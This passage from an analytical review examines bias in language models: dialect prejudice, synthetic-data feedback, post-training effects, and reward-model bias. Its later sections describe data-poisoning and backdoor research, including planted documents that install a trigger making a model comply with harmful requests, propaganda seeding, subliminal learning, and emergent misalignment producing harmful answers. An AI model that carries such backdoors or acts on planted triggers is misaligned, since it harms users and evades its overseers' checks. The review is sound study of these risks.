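*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. It studied ClinicalBERT, a medical model trained on one hospital's notes to fill in missing words. The audit took 98 sentences from those notes, hid a word in each, and changed only the patient's race and gender. It then compared the probabilities the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" with those it assigned when the patient was a white man.

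Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from those in the training notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the bias mostly originates in the model rather than in its training data, and that rebalancing the data is unlikely to be enough.

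In the audit, a result counts as "amplification" when the model's difference has the opposite sign to the difference in the notes, which would usually be called a reversal. If the notes associate refusing treatment with Black patients and the model does not, the model has weakened or reversed the association. A model that exaggerated the association would count as "reflecting" the data, because the sign would match. The 21 results are not evidence of amplification in the ordinary sense, although they might still show that the model departs from its data.

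Even that conclusion is uncertain because the baseline is rough. It counts how often a word appears anywhere in a group's notes, not how often it follows a phrase like the one in the test sentence. It also combines men and women, while the test separates them. Some of the contradictions depend on tiny differences, such as "agreed" appearing 5.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 5.2 times for white patients.

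The samples also appear to be very small. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests that the notes counted for that group contained only about 2,100 words. In a sample that small, one extra use of a word could reverse a result. For "compliance", the audit's main table gives a higher rate for Black patients than for white ones (7.7 against 5.2), but its appendix gives a lower one (6.4 against 8.2). The detailed tables list only 17 of the 32 significant results. A more convincing audit would use much more text and compare each prediction with similar sentences about the same group.

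### Training on synthetic text over several generations

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether bias grows when models repeatedly train on model-written text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training.

The study compared two ways of writing the biographies. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so only about half of the text was synthetic. In the other, it wrote the whole biography after seeing three human-written examples. The study also compared two ways of training. One kept training the same model on its own latest output, while the other trained a fresh copy in each round on the previous model's output. A control model was trained repeatedly on the human-written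 biographies.

To measure bias, they asked each model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they subtracted women's accuracy from men's, then combined the differences into one figure:

Gap = √( average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)² )

The gap was 13.18 percentage points after the initial training on human biographies.

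| Later training | Highest gap | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, continuing human openings | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Same model, writing from examples | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Fresh copy, continuing human openings | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Fresh copy, writing from examples | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human biographies only | 12.57 | 12.57 |

The gap grew in all four experiments with synthetic text, but not in the control. It often grew before the model lost much general ability. In the first experiment, one round of training on synthetic text raised the gap from 13.2 to 15.8 points, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

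Many of the changes in that experiment strengthened existing stereotypes. The model's recognition rate was initially 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses, and after five rounds of synthetic training the gap was 43 points. The gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points. But the gap in favour of female interior designers fell from 30 to 21 points.

In the second experiment, the overall gap returned almost to its starting level, but the model had probably not become fairer. By the fifth round, its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent, and its MMLU score was at the level of random guessing. The gap between groups can shrink when a model makes more mistakes about everyone.

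Whether bias had grown by the final round depends partly on the measure. In the first experiment, the model preferred the stereotype in 58 per cent of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs at the start, 61 per cent after one round and 56 per cent at the end. On another benchmark, SoFA, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. Proskurina and colleagues focus on the increases.

The experiments used a temperature of 0.9, which would raise a 70 per cent share to only about 72 per cent in one generation. Temperature alone may therefore not explain why the gap grew, although the gap was in accuracy rather than share of output. The model may also have made errors that its successors learned.

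These results show that synthetic text can increase bias in a small model. It may not have the same effect in commercial models, because developers normally mix synthetic text with far more varied human text, and often filter it. The control's gap did not grow, but its MMLU score still fell from 42 to 35 per cent, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies harmed the model even without synthetic text. Repeating the experiment with a larger model and a realistic mixture of data would be useful.

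### The claim that models are amplifiers

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They say studies typically find stronger effects in models' output than in either the training data or the people who produced it, which would mean that cleaner data alone could not solve the problem. They cite five studies as evidence of amplification, but by their descriptions, most of these compare models with people, not with training text.

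A dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues found that models made racist judgements about speakers of African American English. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the stereotypes behind these judgements were more negative than anything people today willingly say. But the training text includes older writing and anonymous posts, so it may be more prejudiced than what people tell researchers. A model could therefore seem more racist than survey respondents while accurately reproducing its data.

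Two other studies concern cognitive dissonance and moral decisions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe such effects as often exaggerated "relative to human data", again meaning people's behaviour in experiments. They also describe no comparison with training text for a fourth study, on judging character from faces.

The fifth study is about image generators. Seshadri and colleagues modelled their prompts on that study's, and most of the amplification they first measured disappeared when they used a closer baseline. Their result is a reason not to assume that the model caused the whole difference in the earlier study, but it does not disprove that study, which may have compared the images with something else.

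The five studies may therefore support the claim that models can be more biased than people, but they do not show that models typically exaggerate the bias in their training data. Thaler and colleagues' base model is more direct evidence of amplification, although the comparison with the training text was imperfect.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better evidence against the idea that models only mirror their data. They cite research in which models developed preferences between social groups that had no real difference in ability. The groups were invented, so the training text could not have contained stereotypes about them. They also cite a finding that models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a preference they think is unlikely to come from the data. These biases are new rather than amplified, but they suggest that cleaning the data would not remove every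 bias.

These studies do not test whether models amplify coded hate. Researchers could do so with an open model such as OLMo, by taking passages from its training data that lead up to words such as "globalist" and having the model continue them at several temperatures. Experts could then judge how often the human and generated continuations use a code. Both would follow the same words, which would avoid the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found. The researchers would need to exclude passages that the model had memorised, since it would reproduce those regardless of what it had learned about the code.

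## Whether training after pretraining removes bias or conceals it

Post-training can change what a model writes. In Thaler and colleagues' comparison with Dolma, it shifted OLMo from under-representing women to over-representing them in most jobs. Such a change could mean that training removed a learned association, or only that the association no longer appears in the situations developers check. In the second case, a model might never write a slur and still treat people differently based on cues that raters didn't look for.

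Researchers test whether post-training removes bias or conceals it by comparing overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, with covert bias, which appears only in response to indirect cues such as dialect. If post-training reduces only overt bias, tests that name groups will make a model look fairer than it is.

### Judging speakers by their dialect

The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In their version, called matched guise probing, they give a model a text in African American English or Standard American English and ask it about the person who said it, without mentioning race.

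They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the association score is

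q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ) ]

where aᵢ and sᵢ are the prompts containing the African American and standard versions of tweet i. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3 per cent after every African American version and 0.2 per cent after every standard one, its score would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. A score of 0 would mean that dialect made no difference on average. Hofmann and colleagues also used unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, and got similar results.

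The researchers tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), all now several generations old. The adjectives came from studies in 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the study in 2012. The models' associations with African American English most resembled the answers from 1933, but when the prompt named African Americans, their associations most resembled those from 2012.

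GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant", but it associated African Americans as a named group most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' covert stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the people chose words to describe a named group, while the models reacted to tweets. Asking people to judge the same tweets would be fairer. Human listeners also judge African American English harshly. In one experiment they cite, people thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less trustworthy in that dialect than in the standard one.

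The models' choices about jobs and trials followed the same pattern. They associated speakers of African American English less with jobs in general, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor and economist. The jobs they associated most with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. In one imaginary trial, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in Standard American English. In another, the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose death over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for Standard American English.

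The conviction rates mean little, because a tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of a crime, but the difference between the dialects is informative. A general bias against non-standard English does not seem to explain the difference, because Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither accounted for the results.

### What human feedback changed

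To see whether post-training helped, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives for African Americans, when named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
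| Average rating | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Average rating | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first rating for GPT-3 comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version prints it as 0.221, without the minus sign. The negative figure is almost certainly right, because it fits the adjectives and only it produces the test statistic that both versions report.

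The gap between overt and covert ratings more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, because the overt stereotypes improved while the covert ones barely changed. The claim that human feedback makes the discrepancy worse is based on this wider gap. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the difference in this comparison was not statistically significant.

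The evidence that human feedback did not change covert stereotypes is suggestive but limited. It comes from nine prompts and one pair of commercial models, which may differ in more than human feedback. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the covert rating, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. Human feedback could therefore have made the covert stereotypes somewhat more favourable, though by much less than the 1.27 points it added to the overt rating.

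Hofmann and colleagues suggest that training missed the models' covert associations rather than teaching the models to hide them. In their explanation, developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it. Few of them know about dialect prejudice, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Training would likewise miss codes that raters take literally. Whether training hides bias or misses it, a developer who tests only with prompts that name groups will think the problem is solved.

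### Dialect tests on newer models

Later models still judge African American English harshly. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

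On average, the models answered yes less often for African American English when asked whether the text had a professional tone (by 77 percentage points) and whether the speaker was educated (69), hireable (31) or intelligent (18). They were 15 points more likely to identify anger in it. All 19 models had gaps in these directions, except on intelligence, where 16 did.

The largest of these gaps, on professional tone, is the hardest to interpret. It may simply reflect a convention, since many employers expect standard English, although Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic reason to call the dialect unprofessional. The smaller gaps on intelligence and hireability are better evidence of prejudice, because they concern the person. Törnberg also inserted the dialect features systematically, so his texts may contain more of them than ordinary writing does.

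Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 real tweets. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured bias with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

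When the models scored one tweet at a time, all three favoured the standard version, mostly by small to medium amounts. The gap usually grew when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52 per cent, and it exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, up from eight. Kondapally and colleagues point out that employers often use models to rank candidates, which requires comparing them. But real applicants do not submit the same message in two dialects, and because the paired tweets differ only in dialect, this design may exaggerate its effect on an ordinary ranking.

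Labeling each tweet's dialect made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found less bias when race was explicit. But the tests differ, because Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues' prompts still contained the tweets. A model could have learned to describe a group politely but not to treat that group's writing fairly.

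### Biographies of people with Jewish names

*From Myth to Model*, Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead's study of chatbots and Jewish people, used names instead of dialect. The Jerusalem Post reports that they had GPT-4 Turbo produce 252 Jewish and non-Jewish American names. According to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), the model then invented a home, a job, values and good and bad traits for each name, and wrote a biography of about 100 words. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, and had a model rate the anonymous characters.

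Characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and less likable. "Zachary Oppenheimer" became an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. "Curtis Stewart" became an enthusiast who brings history to life and supports the people around him. When Gutman and Gilead asked which fictional characters the profiles resembled, the answers included Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone.

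This design measures bias in finished writing, which most tests of association do not. Hundreds of Americans who read the biographies with the names removed noticed the same patterns, so the stereotype was in the text and not only in the model's ratings. The findings also held for DeepSeek and Mistral models.

The study is less clear about how much of the pattern is stereotype and how much is demographic fact. If Jewish Americans are more likely to work in finance, a model that gives more of them jobs in finance is partly reproducing a statistic, and high ratings for competence and privilege would follow from the job. The lower likability ratings are harder to explain that way. Gutman and Gilead also did not compare the chatbots with their base models, so the results show that bias remained after post-training but not whether post-training had reduced it.

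Word association tests give similar results. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapted the Implicit Association Test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, where 0 is unbiased. Race had the highest average of the six categories tested, at 0.61. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored only 0.22. The study's interpretation is that more capable models may learn deeper stereotypes, but a very small model may also do the task badly and answer closer to random. Any model asked to match words with groups may produce a stereotype because the task seems to call for one.

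### Whether these tests predict decisions

A biased association need not lead to a decision biased in the same direction. In another experiment, Törnberg inserted different first names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. Eighteen of the models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, by an average of 6 percentage points, yet all 19 were more likely to call them hireable, by an average of 3 points. For Arab names, the hireability advantage was nearly 8 points.

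Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for name-based discrimination in hiring, having trained specifically against it because auditors can easily check for it by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha". This is plausible, but he tested no base models, so he could not see what training had changed. If he is right, post-training can affect a model's response to an indirect cue, since a first name does not state anyone's race. The correction did not generalise to dialect, where the same models' judgements of hireability were strongly biased in the opposite direction.

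Most effects of names were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement among 18 or 19 models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models were probably trained on much of the same web text and were all given the same biographies.

Even experiments that ask a model about hireability don't reproduce a hiring decision. A real screening system would also receive qualifications and experience, which could outweigh dialect or make it matter only between close candidates. Resnik found few systematic studies of harm from models in real use, and none of these experiments measures such harm. A company that uses a model to screen applicants could run a better test by rewriting real applications in another dialect and checking whether the shortlist changes.

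### Where later training helped

Some evidence suggests that post-training can reduce bias on tests that don't ask about it directly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models completed them in ways that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

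Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove dialect bias by training Llama 3.1 to give the African American English version of each tweet the score it had already given the standard English version. This reduced the gap between the two versions, measured by Cohen's d, for about half the traits when the model scored tweets separately, but the results were mixed when it compared them. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, listing intelligence as a success in one place and a failure in another. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better but was less reliable.

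These results strongly suggest that post-training can do more than hide bias. But its effects seem narrow, and a developer who wants a model to treat dialects equally probably has to train and test for that.

### Moving a stereotype between models

If post-training leaves the underlying associations in place, researchers should be able to find them inside the trained model. Yahia and colleagues looked for them with a technique called activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. The method uses benchmark sentence pairs, such as the earlier one about "lazy" or "diligent" people in Italy, and has three steps:

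1. Run the model normally on both sentences and save all the activations. Record how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, as a difference in average log probability.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Italy". The model can no longer tell which country the sentence is about, so the preference should weaken.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation for one token at one layer, and measure how much of the preference returns.

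The share that returns is

NIE = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

where NIE stands for normalised indirect effect. If the preference were 0.20 in the normal run, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after one activation was put back, the NIE would be 0.12 / 0.15, or 0.8. That activation would carry most of the information behind the stereotype.

The cross-model version changes the third step by putting an activation saved from the base model into the post-trained model, or the reverse. The base model's activation restored about as much of the preference as the post-trained model's own activation did. It should not have worked if post-training had rewritten how the model represents the association. The result held in both directions for small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and for stereotypes about gender, race and profession.

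The preferences also changed little. For professions, the average preference for the stereotype rose by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and 10 per cent in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three. On this test, post-training changed neither the behaviour nor the representation very much, so the experiment did not find a bias hidden beneath fair behaviour.

A model may assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence, because people often write such things, and still not write it when a user asks about Italians. Testing that would require patching activations while the model answers questions as an assistant. Running the same experiment on a behavior that post-training is known to change, such as refusing dangerous requests, would also help. If activations transferred just as well there, the stereotype result would be weaker evidence, since a post-trained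 model starts as a copy of its base model and may remain compatible with it in most respects. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared models' behavior to test whether biases come from pretraining or from later training. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example instructions and answers that developers had used to train each one further. They then trained each model on both sets, running each combination three times with different random seeds. Models that share the source of a bias, whether pretraining or instruction data, should behave alike.

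The researchers measured 32 biases, mostly errors of reasoning rather than prejudices about groups. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. They scored each model on every bias and checked which models had similar sets of scores.

Models built on different base models were on average 12 per cent further apart than models that shared one. Grouping the models by instruction data instead gave a difference of only 4 per cent. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

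Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, but the 12 per cent figure shows that the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also have different designs, so the effect of the base model includes more than the effect of its training text. The later training also had large effects. One test measures whether a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. OLMo scored 0.00 on it before instruction training and 0.53 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as instruction training revealing a latent tendency. But instruction training could equally have created the bias, with pretraining determining its direction.

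### How preference training can add a bias

Post-training can also strengthen a bias that no rater wants. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately rigged model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. Mentioning "AI" was a harmless stand-in for a bias.

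GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one without the word.

A reward model learns from such pairs by fitting a score r to each answer, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

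The pairs record which answer won but not why. If the better answer nearly always contains "AI", a reward model can predict the winners by rewarding either the word or quality. This reward model favoured the word, giving the answer with "AI" the higher score in 77 per cent of new pairs with similar content. After reinforcement learning on these scores, the share of the rigged model's answers containing "AI" rose from 19 to 100 per cent.

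The researchers then used the same preference data to train two models that nobody had rigged. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in Qwen3-4B, and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. These figures measure how often a keyword appears, not prejudice. Hahm and colleagues rigged other models to make sexist claims in their better answers, but tested these models only by generating up to 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This selection made sexist answers more common among those kept, but involved no further training.

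The effect depends on a link between bias and quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without "AI" equally good, choosing the highest-scoring answer no longer favoured answers containing the word. They leave open whether such a link arises in normal training, but it might for coded language. If a model's most polished campaign speeches also used "inner city", raters who rewarded the polish would also train the model to use the phrase.

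Existing remedies limited the bias but also reduced the gains in answer quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of answers containing "AI" to 59 and 67 per cent, but the models trained with them beat the original model's answers only 64 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for a third design that did not prevent the bias. When only 5 per cent of the preference pairs favoured the keyword and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, selecting answers by reward still amplified the keyword about as much as it had with fully rigged data.

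## Whether a small amount of planted text can bias a model

Hahm and colleagues tampered with a model before its preference training, which an outsider could not normally do to a commercial chatbot. But anyone can publish text on the web in the hope that models will learn from it. Researchers call planting text this way "data poisoning".

A few hundred planted documents can make a model react to a rare phrase, but changing how it describes a whole group of people seems to take far more. Later training may also undo much of that change.

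### A few hundred documents and a rare phrase

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. From these documents, the models learned to write gibberish after a particular phrase, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

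At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough but 100 were not, and the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would have been 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the total.

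Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they planted examples in post-training data, and a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this result.

These behaviours are narrow, and none of them involves prejudice. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a base model. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says they showed that such behaviour survives, but they do not claim this in their own paper. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

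A trigger resembles a dogwhistle in that it means nothing special to most readers but produces a strong reaction in one audience. Ordinary safety tests can miss it, just as outsiders miss a code. Unlike a dogwhistle, a trigger acts on a program and conveys no message to people. It also does nothing until somebody puts it in a prompt, whereas a politician's dogwhistle reaches everyone who hears the speech.

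### Why an attitude is harder to plant

If a rare trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, those documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, however much other text the developer adds. When planted documents express an attitude towards a group, the model also learns from other text about that group, which can weaken their effect.

Suppose that N ordinary passages discuss a group, that a share q of them are hostile, and that somebody adds n hostile ones. The new hostile share is

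(n + qN) / (n + N)

If a phrase occurs nowhere else in the training text, the planted passages are all the evidence the model has about it. If a million passages discuss a group and 2 per cent of them are hostile, adding 250 hostile passages raises that share to only about 2.02 per cent. Raising it to 10 per cent would take about 89,000 passages, and more if the developer collected more text. This is a simplification, because models also generalise between topics. Planted passages can also be too few even when they are the only ones containing a phrase, since 100 documents failed to plant even a trigger.

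A newly coined code falls between these cases. Little other text mentions an acronym such as the Klan's KLASP, so a small group's posts could largely determine what a model learns about it. The model would still be unlikely to use it in ordinary writing.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a planted preference with no trigger. They pretrained models on web text mixed with short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows results for their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), averaged over three pairs of companies.

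| Planted share of training text | Base model | After instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest share of planted text, roughly 520,000 tokens, clearly shifted the base model's preference, though by only 11 points. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly fewer tokens but reliably made models produce gibberish after a trigger. The comparison is rough because the models and documents differed.

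Most of the shift then disappeared when the model learned from ordinary chat and safety examples, which were not chosen to correct its views on cars or vaccines. Its preference fell to within about 3 points of an unpoisoned model's, and with only 20 test items for each pair of companies, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the shift at the highest share of planted text, so larger models may lose more of it. But results from a model with 1.3 billion parameters can't be confidently extended to a commercial chatbot.

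Planted text also has to get through filtering. In a simulation with the filters for Dolma 3, Graf and colleagues found that 5.5 per cent of pages with planted text got through, compared with 7.2 per cent of similar pages without it. The filters removed most of the planted text mainly because they rejected most pages of that kind. Some developers now also have a model rewrite the text that gets through. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish triggers but left about two-thirds of the planted claims, so it may be a better defence against backdoors than against propaganda.

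The effect of planted falsehoods about known facts also depends on their share of the text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that mixed true and false versions of facts, and the models gave false answers more often as the false share rose. When at least nine-tenths of this material was false, models of every size gave the false answer more than 55 per cent of the time. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after staying stable for a long time, so a developer who tested a model only occasionally could miss the change.

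### State media as seeding on a large scale

The best evidence that web text can shift a broad attitude comes from research on state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned various political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of this material.

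The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles and standard post-training in English, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news and general Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

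This attitude survived post-training, while the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study mostly did not. One possible reason is that the post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and they came at the end of pretraining. The same 6,400 articles might have had much less effect if the researchers had scattered them through a larger Chinese dataset.

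Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this experiment. In a blinded comparison, Waight and colleagues asked nine people to rate pairs of answers to the same political questions about China, one generated in Chinese and one in English. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Each comparison could have other explanations, such as a general difference between what people write in Chinese and English, but the pretraining experiment makes it more plausible that state media had an effect.

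Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but say that it need not be intentional. A government that controls the press produces an enormous amount of text for human readers, and models learn from it too. Few hate groups could match that volume in English, but they might have more influence in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, so a single well-funded publisher can supply a large part of a model's training text in such a language.

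State media also differs from a dogwhistle in that its message is usually plain to anyone who reads the original article. The origin becomes hidden later, when a chatbot repeats the view without the source and a reader takes it for a neutral answer.

### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

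The effect seems alarming for anyone who wants to filter hate from synthetic text, because no reader or word list could find a cat in the numbers. But Nief and colleagues found that, in the open models they tested, it depended on a training technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing every number in a table of the model's parameters, W₀, LoRA leaves the table fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

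W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary training can change 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

The effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The best rank ranged from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way for the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also changes the student's animal preference.

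The effect also depended on the instructions given with the training examples. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it.

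The title of this reply is stronger than its experiments support. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, using the company's training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains those results too. Nief and colleagues also focused mainly on favourite animals, and hateful traits might behave differently.

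Subliminal learning resembles an extreme dogwhistle in that the numbers seem innocent and only a suitable receiver reacts to them. But a dogwhistle has an in-group that understands it, while nobody can read "cat" in these numbers, and nobody chose them to carry a message. The student changes because it and the teacher start as copies of the same model. Developers normally train all of a model's parameters in pretraining, on text from many sources, so these experiments give little reason to think that planted numbers on the web could spread hatred.

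### Training on numbers with hateful associations

Some numbers carry a code that people can read, such as the white supremacist number 1488, which combines 14, for a fourteen-word slogan, with 88, for "Heil Hitler". It appeared in an experiment by Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Resnik cites their work on malicious computer code as a warning about unexpected effects of training.

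Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that the team also trained models to continue lists of numbers. The answers in the training data often included 1488, 666 (the biblical number of the beast), 1312 ("all cops are bastards") and 420 (marijuana). The trained models gave harmful answers to other questions, but only when those questions were formatted like the training examples.

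Of the experiments on planted data, this one most resembles a dogwhistle, because a neo-Nazi would recognise one of the numbers and a person who did not know the codes would not. A model that has read explanations of 1488 on the web might connect the number with the sort of person who uses it, much as McCready's listener infers a persona.

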